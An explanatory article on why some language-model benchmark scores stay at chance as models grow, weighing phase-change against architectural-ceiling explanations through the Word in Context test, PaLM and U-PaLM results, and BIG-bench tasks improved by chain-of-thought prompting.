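# Why a language model's score on a task stays flat as models grow: phase change or architectural ceiling

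## What a flat scaling curve shows, and two ways to explain it

A scaling curve plots language models' scores on a task against their size. On most tasks the score climbs as the models grow, but on some it stays at the level of random guessing, even across models that differ in size by a factor of a thousand. Researchers have two standard explanations for such a flat curve. According to the phase-change explanation, the ability will appear abruptly once models pass some size that nobody has yet reached. According to the architectural-ceiling explanation, the network's design is unsuited to the task, so a larger network of the same design will also fail. Which explanation a laboratory believes determines whether it pays for a larger model or looks for a different design.

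### Size, compute, loss and prompting

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in those layers are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, a program runs the model on real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size, and the number of training tokens, D, measures its data.

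OpenAI built GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller models of the same design, the smallest with 125 million. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for all eight.

Size and data together determine the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explained the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The rule is approximate, and groups differ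 even over which parameters N should include. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens, while a later group counted every parameter.

Prediction error in training is measured by cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If that probability is one half, the loss on the token is 0.69; if it is one tenth, the loss is 2.3. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and this pattern held while N grew roughly a millionfold. A flat curve is puzzling because larger models get better at predicting tokens, which is what they are trained to do, but score no higher on the task.

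Brown and colleagues measured task scores by prompting. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts some solved examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. One-shot prompting uses a single solved example, and zero-shot prompting gives an instruction but no solved examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so a low few-shot score doesn't show whether the same network could do the task after further training on it.

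A researcher draws a scaling curve by plotting such scores against N or C on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies N or C by the same factor. The guessing level is 50 percent on a test with two answer choices, 25 percent with four, and close to zero when the model has to write out the answer.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected scaling curves in which the score stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above chance. They call this change a phase transition, and they call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

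One of the survey's examples is TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model answers questions truthfully. The survey lists four models from DeepMind's Gopher series, with 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. Only the largest did better than guessing, by more than 20 percent. It has 39 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the curve cannot show whether the rise between those two sizes was sudden or gradual.

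The definition applies to an ability only after some model has shown it, so it does not classify a task on which every model still guesses. Wei and colleagues describe such tasks as "prime candidates for future emergence", but they also say that some abilities may never emerge, for instance where a task lies far outside even a very large training set. They do not treat the threshold as fixed for each task, since better training data may bring out an ability in a smaller model.

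### The two explanations in one formula

Write A(N) for the accuracy of a model with N parameters, g for the guessing level, and m for the level at which the score would finally settle. Then

A(N) = g + (m − g) / (1 + (N*/N)ᵏ)

is the guessing level plus a rise centred on a threshold N*. A model of exactly that size has covered half the distance from g to m, and a larger exponent k makes the rise more abrupt. The formula is a simple case of a more general curve that Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted to results from many kinds of network. Their curve can begin with a level stretch at guessing and bend at a set scale.

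Under the phase-change explanation, N* is finite for the present architecture, and someone can afford to build a model larger than N*. Under the architectural-ceiling explanation, this architecture has no N* within practical reach, so A(N) equals g at every size anyone could build. Architecture here means the structure of the computation: the number of layers, which tokens each layer can draw on, and whether results feed back into earlier steps. It does not include the training text, the method of splitting that text into tokens, or the prompt. Most of the models discussed here are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from the tokens read so far.

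Recent papers have defended both explanations. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) found nearly constant accuracy on mathematics exam questions in two separately trained families of transformers, and took the agreement as a sign of an architectural limit. This inference is weak, because the two families can share much besides their architecture, including their training objective and the range of sizes tested. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) comes closer to the phase-change view. In its mathematical model, a task draws on skills at several levels of difficulty. If those levels fall into clusters, accuracy rises in steps with plateaus between them, so a plateau may be followed by another rise. That rise requires another cluster of harder skills, and a plateau can't show whether one exists, because the final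 plateau would look the same as the earlier ones.

The trouble with deciding between the two is easy to see in numbers. Take a two-choice test on which a large enough model would eventually get everything right, and let k be 2:

| Model size as a share of N* | Accuracy if N* exists | Accuracy under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 1/10 | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% |
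| 3 | 95.0% | 50% |

For models up to a tenth of the threshold size, the predictions differ by at most half a percentage point, which no ordinary test can detect. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score, which is the typical distance between measured and true accuracy, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. A real gain in accuracy from 50 to 52 percent is smaller than that error. If a researcher waits for a score two standard errors above guessing (about 54.5 percent) before believing in an improvement, a model with a true accuracy of 52 percent will reach that score in only about 13 tests out of 100. With 2,500 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point and the same gain is just about visible. Real tests are sometimes much shorter. One task that Wei and colleagues plot has 32 questions, and on a two-choice test of that length the standard error is almost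 9 points.

With 500 questions and k at 2, the expected score does not exceed the two-standard-error cutoff until the model reaches about three tenths of the threshold size. With k at 4, it stays below the cutoff until the model is more than half the threshold size, so a sharper rise can be detected only closer to the threshold.

Fitting a curve to the flat part does not solve this problem. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an essay that projected GPT-3's scores to larger models, predicts that scores will follow an S-shape but acknowledges that noisy data rarely show where the bend will come unless many points lie beyond it. Caballero and colleagues found the same limit on four-digit addition, where they varied the number of training examples and averaged more than a thousand training runs at each point. The bend came at around 415 examples, and they could forecast the rest of the curve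 accurately only when they had some points from 720 examples or more.

### Looking beneath the average score

Wei and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks with emergent curves and found that it improved on all six while accuracy was still near chance, so the small models were getting better at something. This could be an early sign that accuracy will rise, but *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* reports the same combination of smoothly falling loss and flat accuracy and interprets it as a ceiling.

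Loss can also fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, loss fell for both right and wrong answers, because larger models gave fewer probabilities close to zero. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the two losses began to separate. The gap between them is probably a better measure to track than the loss on right answers alone.

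Sorting the questions by difficulty may reveal trends that don't show in the average score. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that scores on hard questions first fall with scale and then recover, while scores on easy questions rise, dip and then climb steadily. The opposite movements cancel at first, so the average looks flat until scores on the easy questions recover from their dip, when it rises sharply. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict this threshold, which would be impossible from the average alone. Their method can't make this prediction for a task on which every group of questions stays at chance level, because there are no trends to fit.

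### One success against many failures

The ceiling explanation is easier to refute than the phase-change explanation. Under the ceiling explanation, no model with a given architecture can do the task at any size, so a single success by a larger model with that architecture refutes it. For example, GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of word meaning, but a larger model of the same general type passed. The phase-change explanation requires only that some size, N*, is sufficient. However many sizes fail, a supporter can still place N* just above the largest one tested.

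A success counts only if the score exceeds guessing by more than sampling error and the test questions were not in the training text. The architecture must also stay fixed, but enlarging a transformer usually means adding layers. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and the largest has 96. Wei and colleagues observe that the number of layers a task needs might grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential computing steps it requires. If a 96-layer model succeeds, transformers as a class have no ceiling on that task, but 12-layer transformers may still have one.

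Flat data cannot refute a threshold, but they can make one less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives the two explanations equal odds and thinks that a threshold, if it exists, is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten tenfold increases in compute. After five increases with no improvement, half of the possible thresholds have been ruled out, and her probability for the phase-change explanation should drop from one half to one third. After nine, it should be about 9 percent. These figures depend on her having set an outer limit for N*. Someone who sets no limit can always place the threshold beyond the largest model tested, so the phase-change explanation is testable only when its supporter names a maximum size.

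Supporters of an architectural ceiling need stronger evidence than repeated failures. For a few tasks, they have mathematical proofs that certain networks cannot do certain computations.

### What "the architecture cannot" may mean

People who say that an architecture cannot do a task may have any of three claims in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

The strictest claim is that the task is not expressible, meaning that no setting of the weights computes the right answers. More data or better training would then not help. Only a proof can establish this claim, and a single working set of weights disproves it, even if the weights were written by hand. A task that a network with 12 layers cannot express may be expressible with 96, in which case the smaller network's limit is a size threshold. It is a ceiling in the full sense only if no network of practical size can express the task.

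A model can also be capable of expressing a solution to a task but fail to learn it, because training on the available data does not find the weights that would work. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists what continued improvement with scale requires. The architecture must be able to express the right functions, remain numerically stable, and pass a useful training signal to most of its parameters. The optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, must keep lowering the loss as far as the data and architecture allow, and many optimisers fail to do so.

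Repeated training runs can expose this kind of failure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared runs that differed in their seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights. On adding and counting tasks, the results split into two groups when models had about the minimum capacity the task requires. If some runs succeed and others at the same model size fail, the architecture can express the task and the failures come from training. The largest language models are too expensive to train many times, so each point on a published scaling curve usually represents one run, and a low point may be the result of an unlucky run.

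The weakest claim is that the architecture could learn the task, but only at a scale too expensive for anyone to train. This is hard to distinguish from a phase change with a very large N*, because the disagreement is only about whether training at that scale is practical. What counts as practical changes quickly. PaLM, Google's 2022 model, took about eight times the training compute of GPT-3. Anyone who claims this kind of ceiling should therefore state the compute budget they have in mind.

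### Other reasons for a flat curve

Some flat curves have little to do with size or architecture. The metric may give no credit for partial progress. *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares this to recording only whether an athlete cleared a one-metre hurdle, even as her jumps get steadily higher. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, may hide the individual letters or digits the task depends on. The training objective may be a poor match for the task, since practice at predicting the next token need not teach a model to compare two passages or fill a gap using the text on both sides. The training data may contain too few examples of the skill, or none in the relevant language. Or the model may be able to pick out the right answer but fail to write it in the format the scoring program accepts.

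Other factors, such as the tokeniser, can keep a model's score at guessing level even when its architecture is adequate and it is already large enough. If a new tokeniser raises the score of a model with the same architecture and number of parameters, the architecture had not imposed a ceiling, and a larger model was not needed.

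## A word-meaning test that GPT-3 failed and a larger model passed

Each question in the Word in Context (WiC) test gives two sentences that contain the same noun or verb, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. In one sample question, the word is "bed" and the sentences are "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep", so the answer is no.

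GPT-3 did no better than guessing on this test in 2020, and its developers suspected that its architecture was partly responsible. Two years later PaLM, a larger model that also processes text from left to right, did better than guessing. Wei and colleagues cite this as an example of an ability that appeared with more scale after researchers had looked elsewhere for the cause of the low score.

### Where the questions come from

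*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) takes its example sentences from WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, three dictionary-like databases. The right answer is yes if the database lists both sentences in a pair under the same sense of the word they share. Half the answers are yes, so guessing scores 50 percent. Dictionaries often divide meanings more finely than readers do (WordNet lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run"), so *WiC* leaves out pairs whose senses are closely related.

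Four people then answered 100 questions each without seeing any dictionary senses. On average, they agreed with the official answers 80 percent of the time. On a sample of the removed pairs, agreement was only 57 percent. The finished test has 5,428 training questions, 638 development questions for researchers to use while adjusting their methods, and 1,400 final test questions. The standard error of a score from random guessing is 2.0 points on the development set and 1.3 on the test set.

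### GPT-3's scores

With 32 solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4 percent on the test set. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but none produced a strong score. With one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained with somewhat more compute, also did no better than guessing.

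Brown and colleagues list scores of 0 percent for models given no solved examples. To get every two-choice question wrong, a model would have to tell the meanings apart perfectly and then give the opposite answer, so the zeros probably mean that the models' answers weren't in the form the scoring program required.

The one result that looked better was the largest model's score of about 55 percent on the development set with 32 examples, which is 2.5 standard errors above guessing. Wei and colleagues note that this gain did not seem to come from scale and did not hold on the test set. It could have been luck. Eight model sizes and two kinds of prompt gave 16 scores, and if all 16 came from independent guessing, at least one would reach 55 percent about one time in ten.

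### Why reading from left to right might matter

In GPT-3, the calculation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. In the sample question, the words "of the river" come after "bed", so the network's representation of "bed" can't include the most useful clue. This left-to-right design makes the comparison more awkward, but the network can still combine "bed" with "river" at a later token, and by the end of the prompt it can draw on both sentences.

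A bidirectional network such as BERT, a Google model from 2018, can use the text on both sides of each token to interpret it. Such networks also usually train on a different objective, called denoising, in which they predict hidden tokens from the surrounding text.

Brown and colleagues suggested that these differences might explain the WiC score. GPT-3 was also weak on some other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. The researchers expected a large bidirectional model to do better after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) and proposed building one at GPT-3's scale, but they did not claim that a larger GPT-3 would fail.

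On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one sentence implies another, every GPT-3 model except the largest scored no better than guessing. On the third of the test's three rounds, the largest model scored almost halfway between guessing and the best known score. Scores on one comparison task were therefore already improving with scale under the same left-to-right design, which is a reason for caution about blaming that design for GPT-3's failure on the word-meaning test.

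### PaLM at two sizes

Google trained PaLM in several sizes. The 62-billion-parameter version took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations to train, slightly fewer than GPT-3, and scored near chance on WiC. The 540-billion-parameter version took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and scored above chance without the architectural changes that Brown and colleagues had suggested. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that this larger version scored 59.1 percent with no solved examples.

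Comparing the two PaLM models is better evidence than comparing PaLM with GPT-3, because GPT-3 and PaLM differ in training text and design details as well as size. The differences in text and design matter, because the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing on 14 other tasks where the much larger GPT-3 did not. The two PaLM models share most of these features and processed about the same amount of text. The rule for training compute gives roughly 800 billion tokens for the smaller model and 780 billion for the larger.

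Tay and colleagues also tested the 540-billion-parameter network partway through its training, a comparison that keeps even the number of layers fixed. The table lists those scores with the earlier ones in order of training compute. The compute for the two partly trained networks comes from the same rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | WiC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | near guessing |
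| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 49.4% (32 examples) |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ | near guessing (one example) |
| PaLM, after 182 billion tokens | 540 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 50.8% (no examples) |
| PaLM, after 329 billion tokens | 540 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 53.8% (no examples) |
| PaLM, after 780 billion tokens | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 59.1% (no examples) |

After 182 billion tokens, PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and had used nearly twice the compute, but it still scored no better than chance. Parameters alone were not enough, so the threshold N* in the previous section's formula must depend on how long the network trains. The rise also looks gradual, since the middle score lies between the other two, though three scores from one training run can't rule out a jump.

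PaLM's score of 59.1 percent is only slightly above the 58.7 percent that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados got with a crude method. The method averages the word vectors in each sentence, ignores word order, and answers yes if the two averages are similar enough. They tuned the similarity cutoff on labelled questions. PaLM had no such tuning, but its score could still come largely from detecting whether the two sentences share a topic. The result refutes the claim that left-to-right transformers can do no better than chance on WiC, but it doesn't show whether they could reach the human score of 80 percent.

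### Small models that had already passed

BERT-Large has 340 million parameters, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's total, and it scored 69.6 percent on WiC after fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model that Brown and colleagues list reached 76.1 percent. Fine-tuning confounds this apparently strong evidence for bidirectional networks, because it adjusted BERT-Large's parameters on thousands of labelled questions, while GPT-3 had only 32 examples in a prompt.

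Fine-tuning also seems to work for left-to-right networks. Tay and colleagues fine-tuned the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that includes WiC, and it averaged 89.5 percent. If its WiC score had stayed at 50, its other seven scores would need to average about 95, but the best scores that Brown and colleagues list for those seven tasks average about 91. So the model, which had scored near chance on WiC when prompted, very probably passed it after fine-tuning, with no increase in size.

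Fine-tuning doesn't account for all of BERT's advantage. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also tested BERT without changing its parameters. They took the vector that BERT computes for the target word in each sentence, measured the distance between the two vectors, and judged the word to have the same meaning in both sentences if the distance fell below a cutoff. This method scored 65.5 percent with BERT-Large and 65.4 percent with a smaller version of 110 million parameters. It scored 57.7 percent with ELMo, an older system which they describe as mainly unidirectional. The gap between BERT and ELMo fits the diagnosis of Brown and colleagues, although the two systems also differ in ways other than direction.

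The distance method also reads the network's internal vectors, whereas GPT-3 had to answer in words, so GPT-3 may have contained more relevant information than its answers showed. *Reassessing Semantic Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models through the Word-in-Context Task* (2024) tested this by having GPT-3 write descriptions of the word's meaning and training a separate classifier on them. The classifier scored far higher than GPT-3 did when asked the question directly. Some of the improvement must come from the classifier's training, but the classifier could not have done so well if the descriptions had been useless. With the later GPT-4, the classifier did slightly worse than the model's direct answers, so GPT-4 could readily turn what it could describe into a yes or no.

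### Changing the objective

Tay and colleagues came close to running the experiment that Brown and colleagues had proposed. They briefly continued training PaLM on a mixture of objectives. Half of the mixture was continuing a passage from a given opening, and the other half was denoising, which means restoring missing stretches of text, some about three tokens long and others much longer. They also changed the attention pattern so that each token in the prompt could draw on text to both sides. They called the resulting model U-PaLM.

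For the largest model, this extra training used about 1.3 billion tokens and added 0.16 percent to the compute, and all the text came from PaLM's original training mixture. Tay and colleagues started from each of the three stages in the table. The WiC score rose from 50.8 to 52.2 percent at the first stage, from 53.8 to 58.0 at the second, and from 59.1 to 62.2 at the third. At the second stage, U-PaLM almost matched the fully trained PaLM with less than half its compute.

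Sampling error could explain any one of these differences, but they all go in the same direction, and the fully trained U-PaLM beat PaLM on 21 of the 26 language tasks that Tay and colleagues compared. The new objective most likely produced a real but modest gain. At the first stage, the model trained with it still scored within sampling error of guessing on WiC, so the objective could not replace the rest of the training on that task.

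The effect was larger on some other tasks. Tay and colleagues chose 21 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, on which PaLM had either improved only at 540 billion parameters or remained weak even at that size. U-PaLM with 540 billion parameters did better on 19 of them, and on several its score began to climb at 62 billion. On two tasks, U-PaLM with 8 billion parameters outscored PaLM with 540 billion. One was working out whether a list of walking instructions leads back to the start, and the other was naming a shape from its drawing commands.

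A left-to-right design can therefore raise the model size a task requires by a large factor without imposing a ceiling. Tay and colleagues changed the attention pattern and the training objective together, so it is uncertain how much of this effect comes from architecture. Training a model with only one of these changes would separate the two causes.

### Recent models and doubtful answers

Left-to-right models have since scored well above PaLM. By 2024, a language model with elaborate prompting had reached 84.3 percent on the original questions, slightly above the human estimate. But those questions have been public for years and may have entered the training text. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), who include WiC's two creators, avoided this problem in *WiC is Not WSD* by building 1,185 new questions from WordNet in much the same way as the originals.

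Llama 3, a family of left-to-right models from Meta, scored 59.1 percent on the new questions with 8 billion parameters and 75.1 percent with 70 billion. Another Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained further, scored 69.9 percent. Further training alone may have closed most of the gap between the two sizes.

Zhou and colleagues also found that many apparent errors come from questions whose official answer is debatable. One pair uses "club" for a social or sports club and for a body that makes administrative decisions. The official answer is that the meaning is the same, but a model that distinguishes senses more finely will answer that it differs. When the prompt listed the word's possible senses, the average score of six models rose from 67.7 to 71.9 percent. Unclear boundaries between senses may explain only part of this gain, because the list also gives the model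 more information about the word. Without the list, asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering lowered the average slightly, to 66.8 percent, perhaps because it encouraged them to look for small differences.

The human results from 2018 provide similar evidence. Two people who each matched the official answers 80 percent of the time and made their errors independently would agree with each other on about 68 percent of questions. The two annotators who had 50 questions in common agreed on 80 percent of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that people sometimes disagree with the dictionary in the same way.

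*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found a similar problem in a related task, where a system picks a word's sense from a list. The study scored the same answers against the labels after each round of corrections. The last round alone raised language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but those of systems trained specifically for the task by at most 0.7.

Debatable answers can't explain why GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, since a model that handled the clear questions well would still score far above 50. They do make a scaling curve look flatter. Suppose the official answer is wrong for a fraction e of the questions, at random, and a model's true accuracy is a. Its measured accuracy is then

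a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

which moves the score towards 50 percent by a factor of 1 − 2e. If e is 0.2, a model with a true accuracy of 55 percent will score 53 on average. On the development set, a score has to reach about 54 percent to stand two standard errors above guessing, and with this much noise that requires a true accuracy of nearly 57. A researcher who wanted to detect the same true improvement as on a test without such noise would need almost three times as many questions.

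## BIG-bench tasks stuck at chance in 2022, and what moved them

Word in Context is a single test, so its history can't show how often a flat curve later rises. BIG-bench gives a better idea, because in 2022 even the largest models scored no better than chance on dozens of its tasks. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), 450 authors from 132 institutions built it from tasks they believed to be beyond language models, on subjects from linguistics and physics to film recommendation. The best models of 2022 averaged less than 20 on a scale where a human expert should score close to 100.

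### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Wei and colleagues counted 210 tasks in the collection and sorted them by how the score changed with model size. They used results from GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA, a family of Google models with up to 137 billion parameters. Their printed lists give these totals:

| How the score behaved | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly with size | 58 | object counting, unit conversion |
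| Left chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | word unscrambling, logical deduction |
| Left chance only with PaLM | 42 | English proverbs, geometric shapes |
| Stayed at chance for every model | 45 | sudoku, web of lies |
| Other | 40 | TruthfulQA, movie recommendation |

The 40 other tasks include 27 on which models beat guessing but size made no consistent difference, and five on which larger models did worse. The remaining eight had too few questions, incomplete results or some other oddity.

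Before PaLM, 87 tasks had flat curves. PaLM beat guessing on 42 of them, or 48 percent, so a prediction that the next large model would succeed on a given task would have been right about half the time.

Size alone did not produce all 42 successes. On 14 of those tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat guessing while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training text, with more program code and more languages, and they also mention that it splits numbers into single digits. Testing each difference separately would have been too expensive. The training text is the obvious candidate for one of the 14 tasks, question answering in Persian. Few of the others involve numbers, so splitting them into digits probably explains little.

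As with Word in Context, comparing the two larger PaLM models removes most of this problem. The 62-billion-parameter model still scored at chance on 87 − 14 = 73 tasks. The 540-billion-parameter model, with about nine times the compute, scored above chance on 28 of those, or 38 percent, which is a better estimate of the effect of scale alone. The imaginary forecaster in the first section, who gave even odds that a threshold existed and spread that probability over ten tenfold increases in compute, would have expected only 5 percent of flat tasks to rise with the next increase. Her estimate was far too low for tasks like these. But the 45 tasks that stayed flat are presumably harder on average, so the next ninefold increase may raise a smaller share of them.

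### How firm the labels are

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that "near-random" is a subjective standard. Two of them worked through the tasks together and labelled a task emergent only when they confidently agreed.

Some tasks must still have been hard to classify. Tay and colleagues report that the largest PaLM scored 54.2 percent on hyperbaton, a task about the normal order of adjectives in English, and 55.3 percent on navigate, which asks whether a list of walking instructions leads back to the start. Both tasks offer two answers, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), so chance is 50 percent. Yet Wei and colleagues list hyperbaton among the tasks that left chance with PaLM and navigate among the flat ones. They may have used results from different prompts, but scores this near 50 percent could reasonably go on either list. If a stricter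 judge moved ten of the 42 tasks to the flat list, the rate would fall from 48 to 37 percent. A task can also count as having left chance with a low score, as Word in Context did when PaLM scored 59 percent.

### What stayed flat

Contributors to BIG-bench labelled their tasks with keywords. Visual reasoning had the largest share of flat tasks, 8 out of 13, compared with 45 of the 170 tasks with a clear pattern. The models could read only text, and the flat tasks included recognising photographs, handwritten digits or Japanese characters from a text version of the image. Flat curves were also common among tasks with keywords for non-language material, repeated interaction, long context, computer code and multiple steps.

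With only 13 tasks, luck could account for part of the result. If flat tasks were spread across categories at random, a given category of 13 would contain eight or more of them slightly less than 1% of the time. Wei and colleagues compared dozens of keywords, so one result this extreme would not be very surprising.

Other tasks probably stayed flat for reasons unrelated to architecture. Scores on a task about common misconceptions rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, while scores on the Russian version stayed flat. A transformer's architecture treats Russian and English the same way, so a shortage of Russian training text is a likelier cause. The list of flat tasks also includes the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles that researchers kept working on long afterward.

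### Asking the model to write out its steps

Some of the flat curves rose when researchers changed only the prompt. In answer-only prompting, each example in the prompt is a question with its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the steps that lead to each answer, which prompts the model to write out its own steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that scores on many reasoning tasks were flat with answer-only prompts but rose steeply with model size when models wrote out their steps.

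In one task, a coin starts heads up, each person in a list either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to decide whether it is still heads up. With answer-only prompts, the largest PaLM could solve this, but the largest LaMDA could not. When the questions involved more people than the examples in the prompt, answer-only prompting failed for PaLM too. When the models wrote out their steps, scores on these longer questions rose with model size.

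Tracking shuffled objects, one of the 45 flat tasks, has a similar structure. This example shortens a question from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). Bob is dancing with Jamie, Claire with Patrick and Fred with Melissa. Fred and Bob switch partners, then Fred and Claire, then Claire and Bob. Who is Fred dancing with at the end?

With an answer-only prompt, the model has to produce "Patrick" straight after the question. It must work out the combined effect of all the switches in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, even though the result of each switch depends on the one before. With a chain of thought, it can write something like this:

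| After | Bob's partner | Claire's partner | Fred's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Jamie | Patrick | Melissa |
| Fred and Bob switch | Melissa | Patrick | Jamie |
| Fred and Claire switch | Melissa | Jamie | Patrick |
| Claire and Bob switch | Jamie | Melissa | Patrick |

To write each row, the model needs only the row above and one switch. It also runs through its layers again for every token it writes, and theorists have described precisely how this adds computing power. To give the final answer, the model then only has to copy the last entry.

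Wei, Wang and colleagues found that prompting models to write out reasoning steps improved scores only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with answer-only prompts.

This may be because errors compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For seven steps, this is 8 percent if p is 0.7, 48 percent if p is 0.9, and 93 percent if p is 0.99. Guessing among seven dancers gives 14 percent, so a model with unreliable steps could do better by guessing. If p improved steadily, the final score would rise steeply.

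### Twenty-three hard tasks

BIG-Bench Hard made it possible to compare the two kinds of prompt on many difficult tasks. Suzgun and colleagues assembled it in 2022, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) describes how they chose the tasks. They left out tasks that were very small, had no human scores or were awkward to mark, and also every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. Among the 23 tasks that remained, the number on which a model had beaten the average rater therefore started at zero.

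*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives averages over the 23 tasks. The average human rater scored 68 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, scored 55 percent with answer-only prompts and 72 percent with written steps. Written steps also raised the score of a version of Google's PaLM 2 from 49 to 61 percent. Of the four OpenAI models compared, only the largest gained from written steps, which fits the earlier finding about size. GPT-4 later matched or beat humans on 17 of the 23 tasks, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*.

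The gain depended heavily on worked examples of the same task. When Li and colleagues used examples from other tasks, text-davinci-003 scored 50 percent with answer-only prompts and 55 percent with written steps. The same-task examples must have supplied much of the procedure, at least for models of that period.

Even so, the reasoning steps in the examples did not have to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the steps to contain nonsense, kept the correct final answers, and tested the result on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code. On average, the nonsensical steps helped almost as much as valid ones. The researchers also found mistakes in the original examples for three tasks, all on the flat list: multistep arithmetic, navigate and web of lies. In the arithmetic example, −41 becomes −61 from one line to the next, and −61 times −3 is then given as 123.

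The nonsense was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that Codex could reach right answers through wrong steps of its own. The examples may have worked mainly by showing Codex that it should write something before answering.

What the model writes does seem to matter. Wei, Wang and colleagues had models write a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra forward passes but no intermediate results. On school maths problems, the dots worked no better than answer-only prompting. Steps written after the answer didn't help either, so the benefit came from having intermediate results before the answer. The result with dots is weaker evidence than it looks, because nothing in training had taught the models to use dots for calculation.

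### What happened to the flat tasks

Six of the 45 flat tasks are in BIG-Bench Hard: formal fallacies, multistep arithmetic, navigate, salient translation error detection, tracking shuffled objects and web of lies. Kazemi and colleagues report that by early 2025 the best models averaged above 90 percent across the set's 23 tasks, which means their shortfalls from 100 percent added up to less than 230 percentage points. If arithmetic, shuffled objects and the three two-choice tasks (formal fallacies, navigate and web of lies) had all stayed at chance, the shortfalls on those five tasks alone would have added up to about 330. So at least some of the formerly flat tasks had risen well above chance.

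A high score does not always prove that a model has the intended skill. In the geometric shapes task, a model has to name a shape from its drawing commands, and Kazemi and colleagues noticed that the answer was a triangle whenever there were three line commands.

**Multistep arithmetic** asks for the value of expressions such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), which is −228. Li and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write a short program for each question. A Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the model worked out the results of the others. The average over all 23 tasks was 84 percent, compared with 72 for a chain of thought. With the interpreter alone it was only 48, because tasks such as recognising sarcasm are hard to turn into code that Python can run. On multistep arithmetic, where Python can run all the code, the score was close to 100. The interpreter did the calculating,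 so that score shows that the model could translate the question into code, not that it could do the arithmetic. Models were also weak at writing programs in 2022, when two tasks that tested it were on the flat list.

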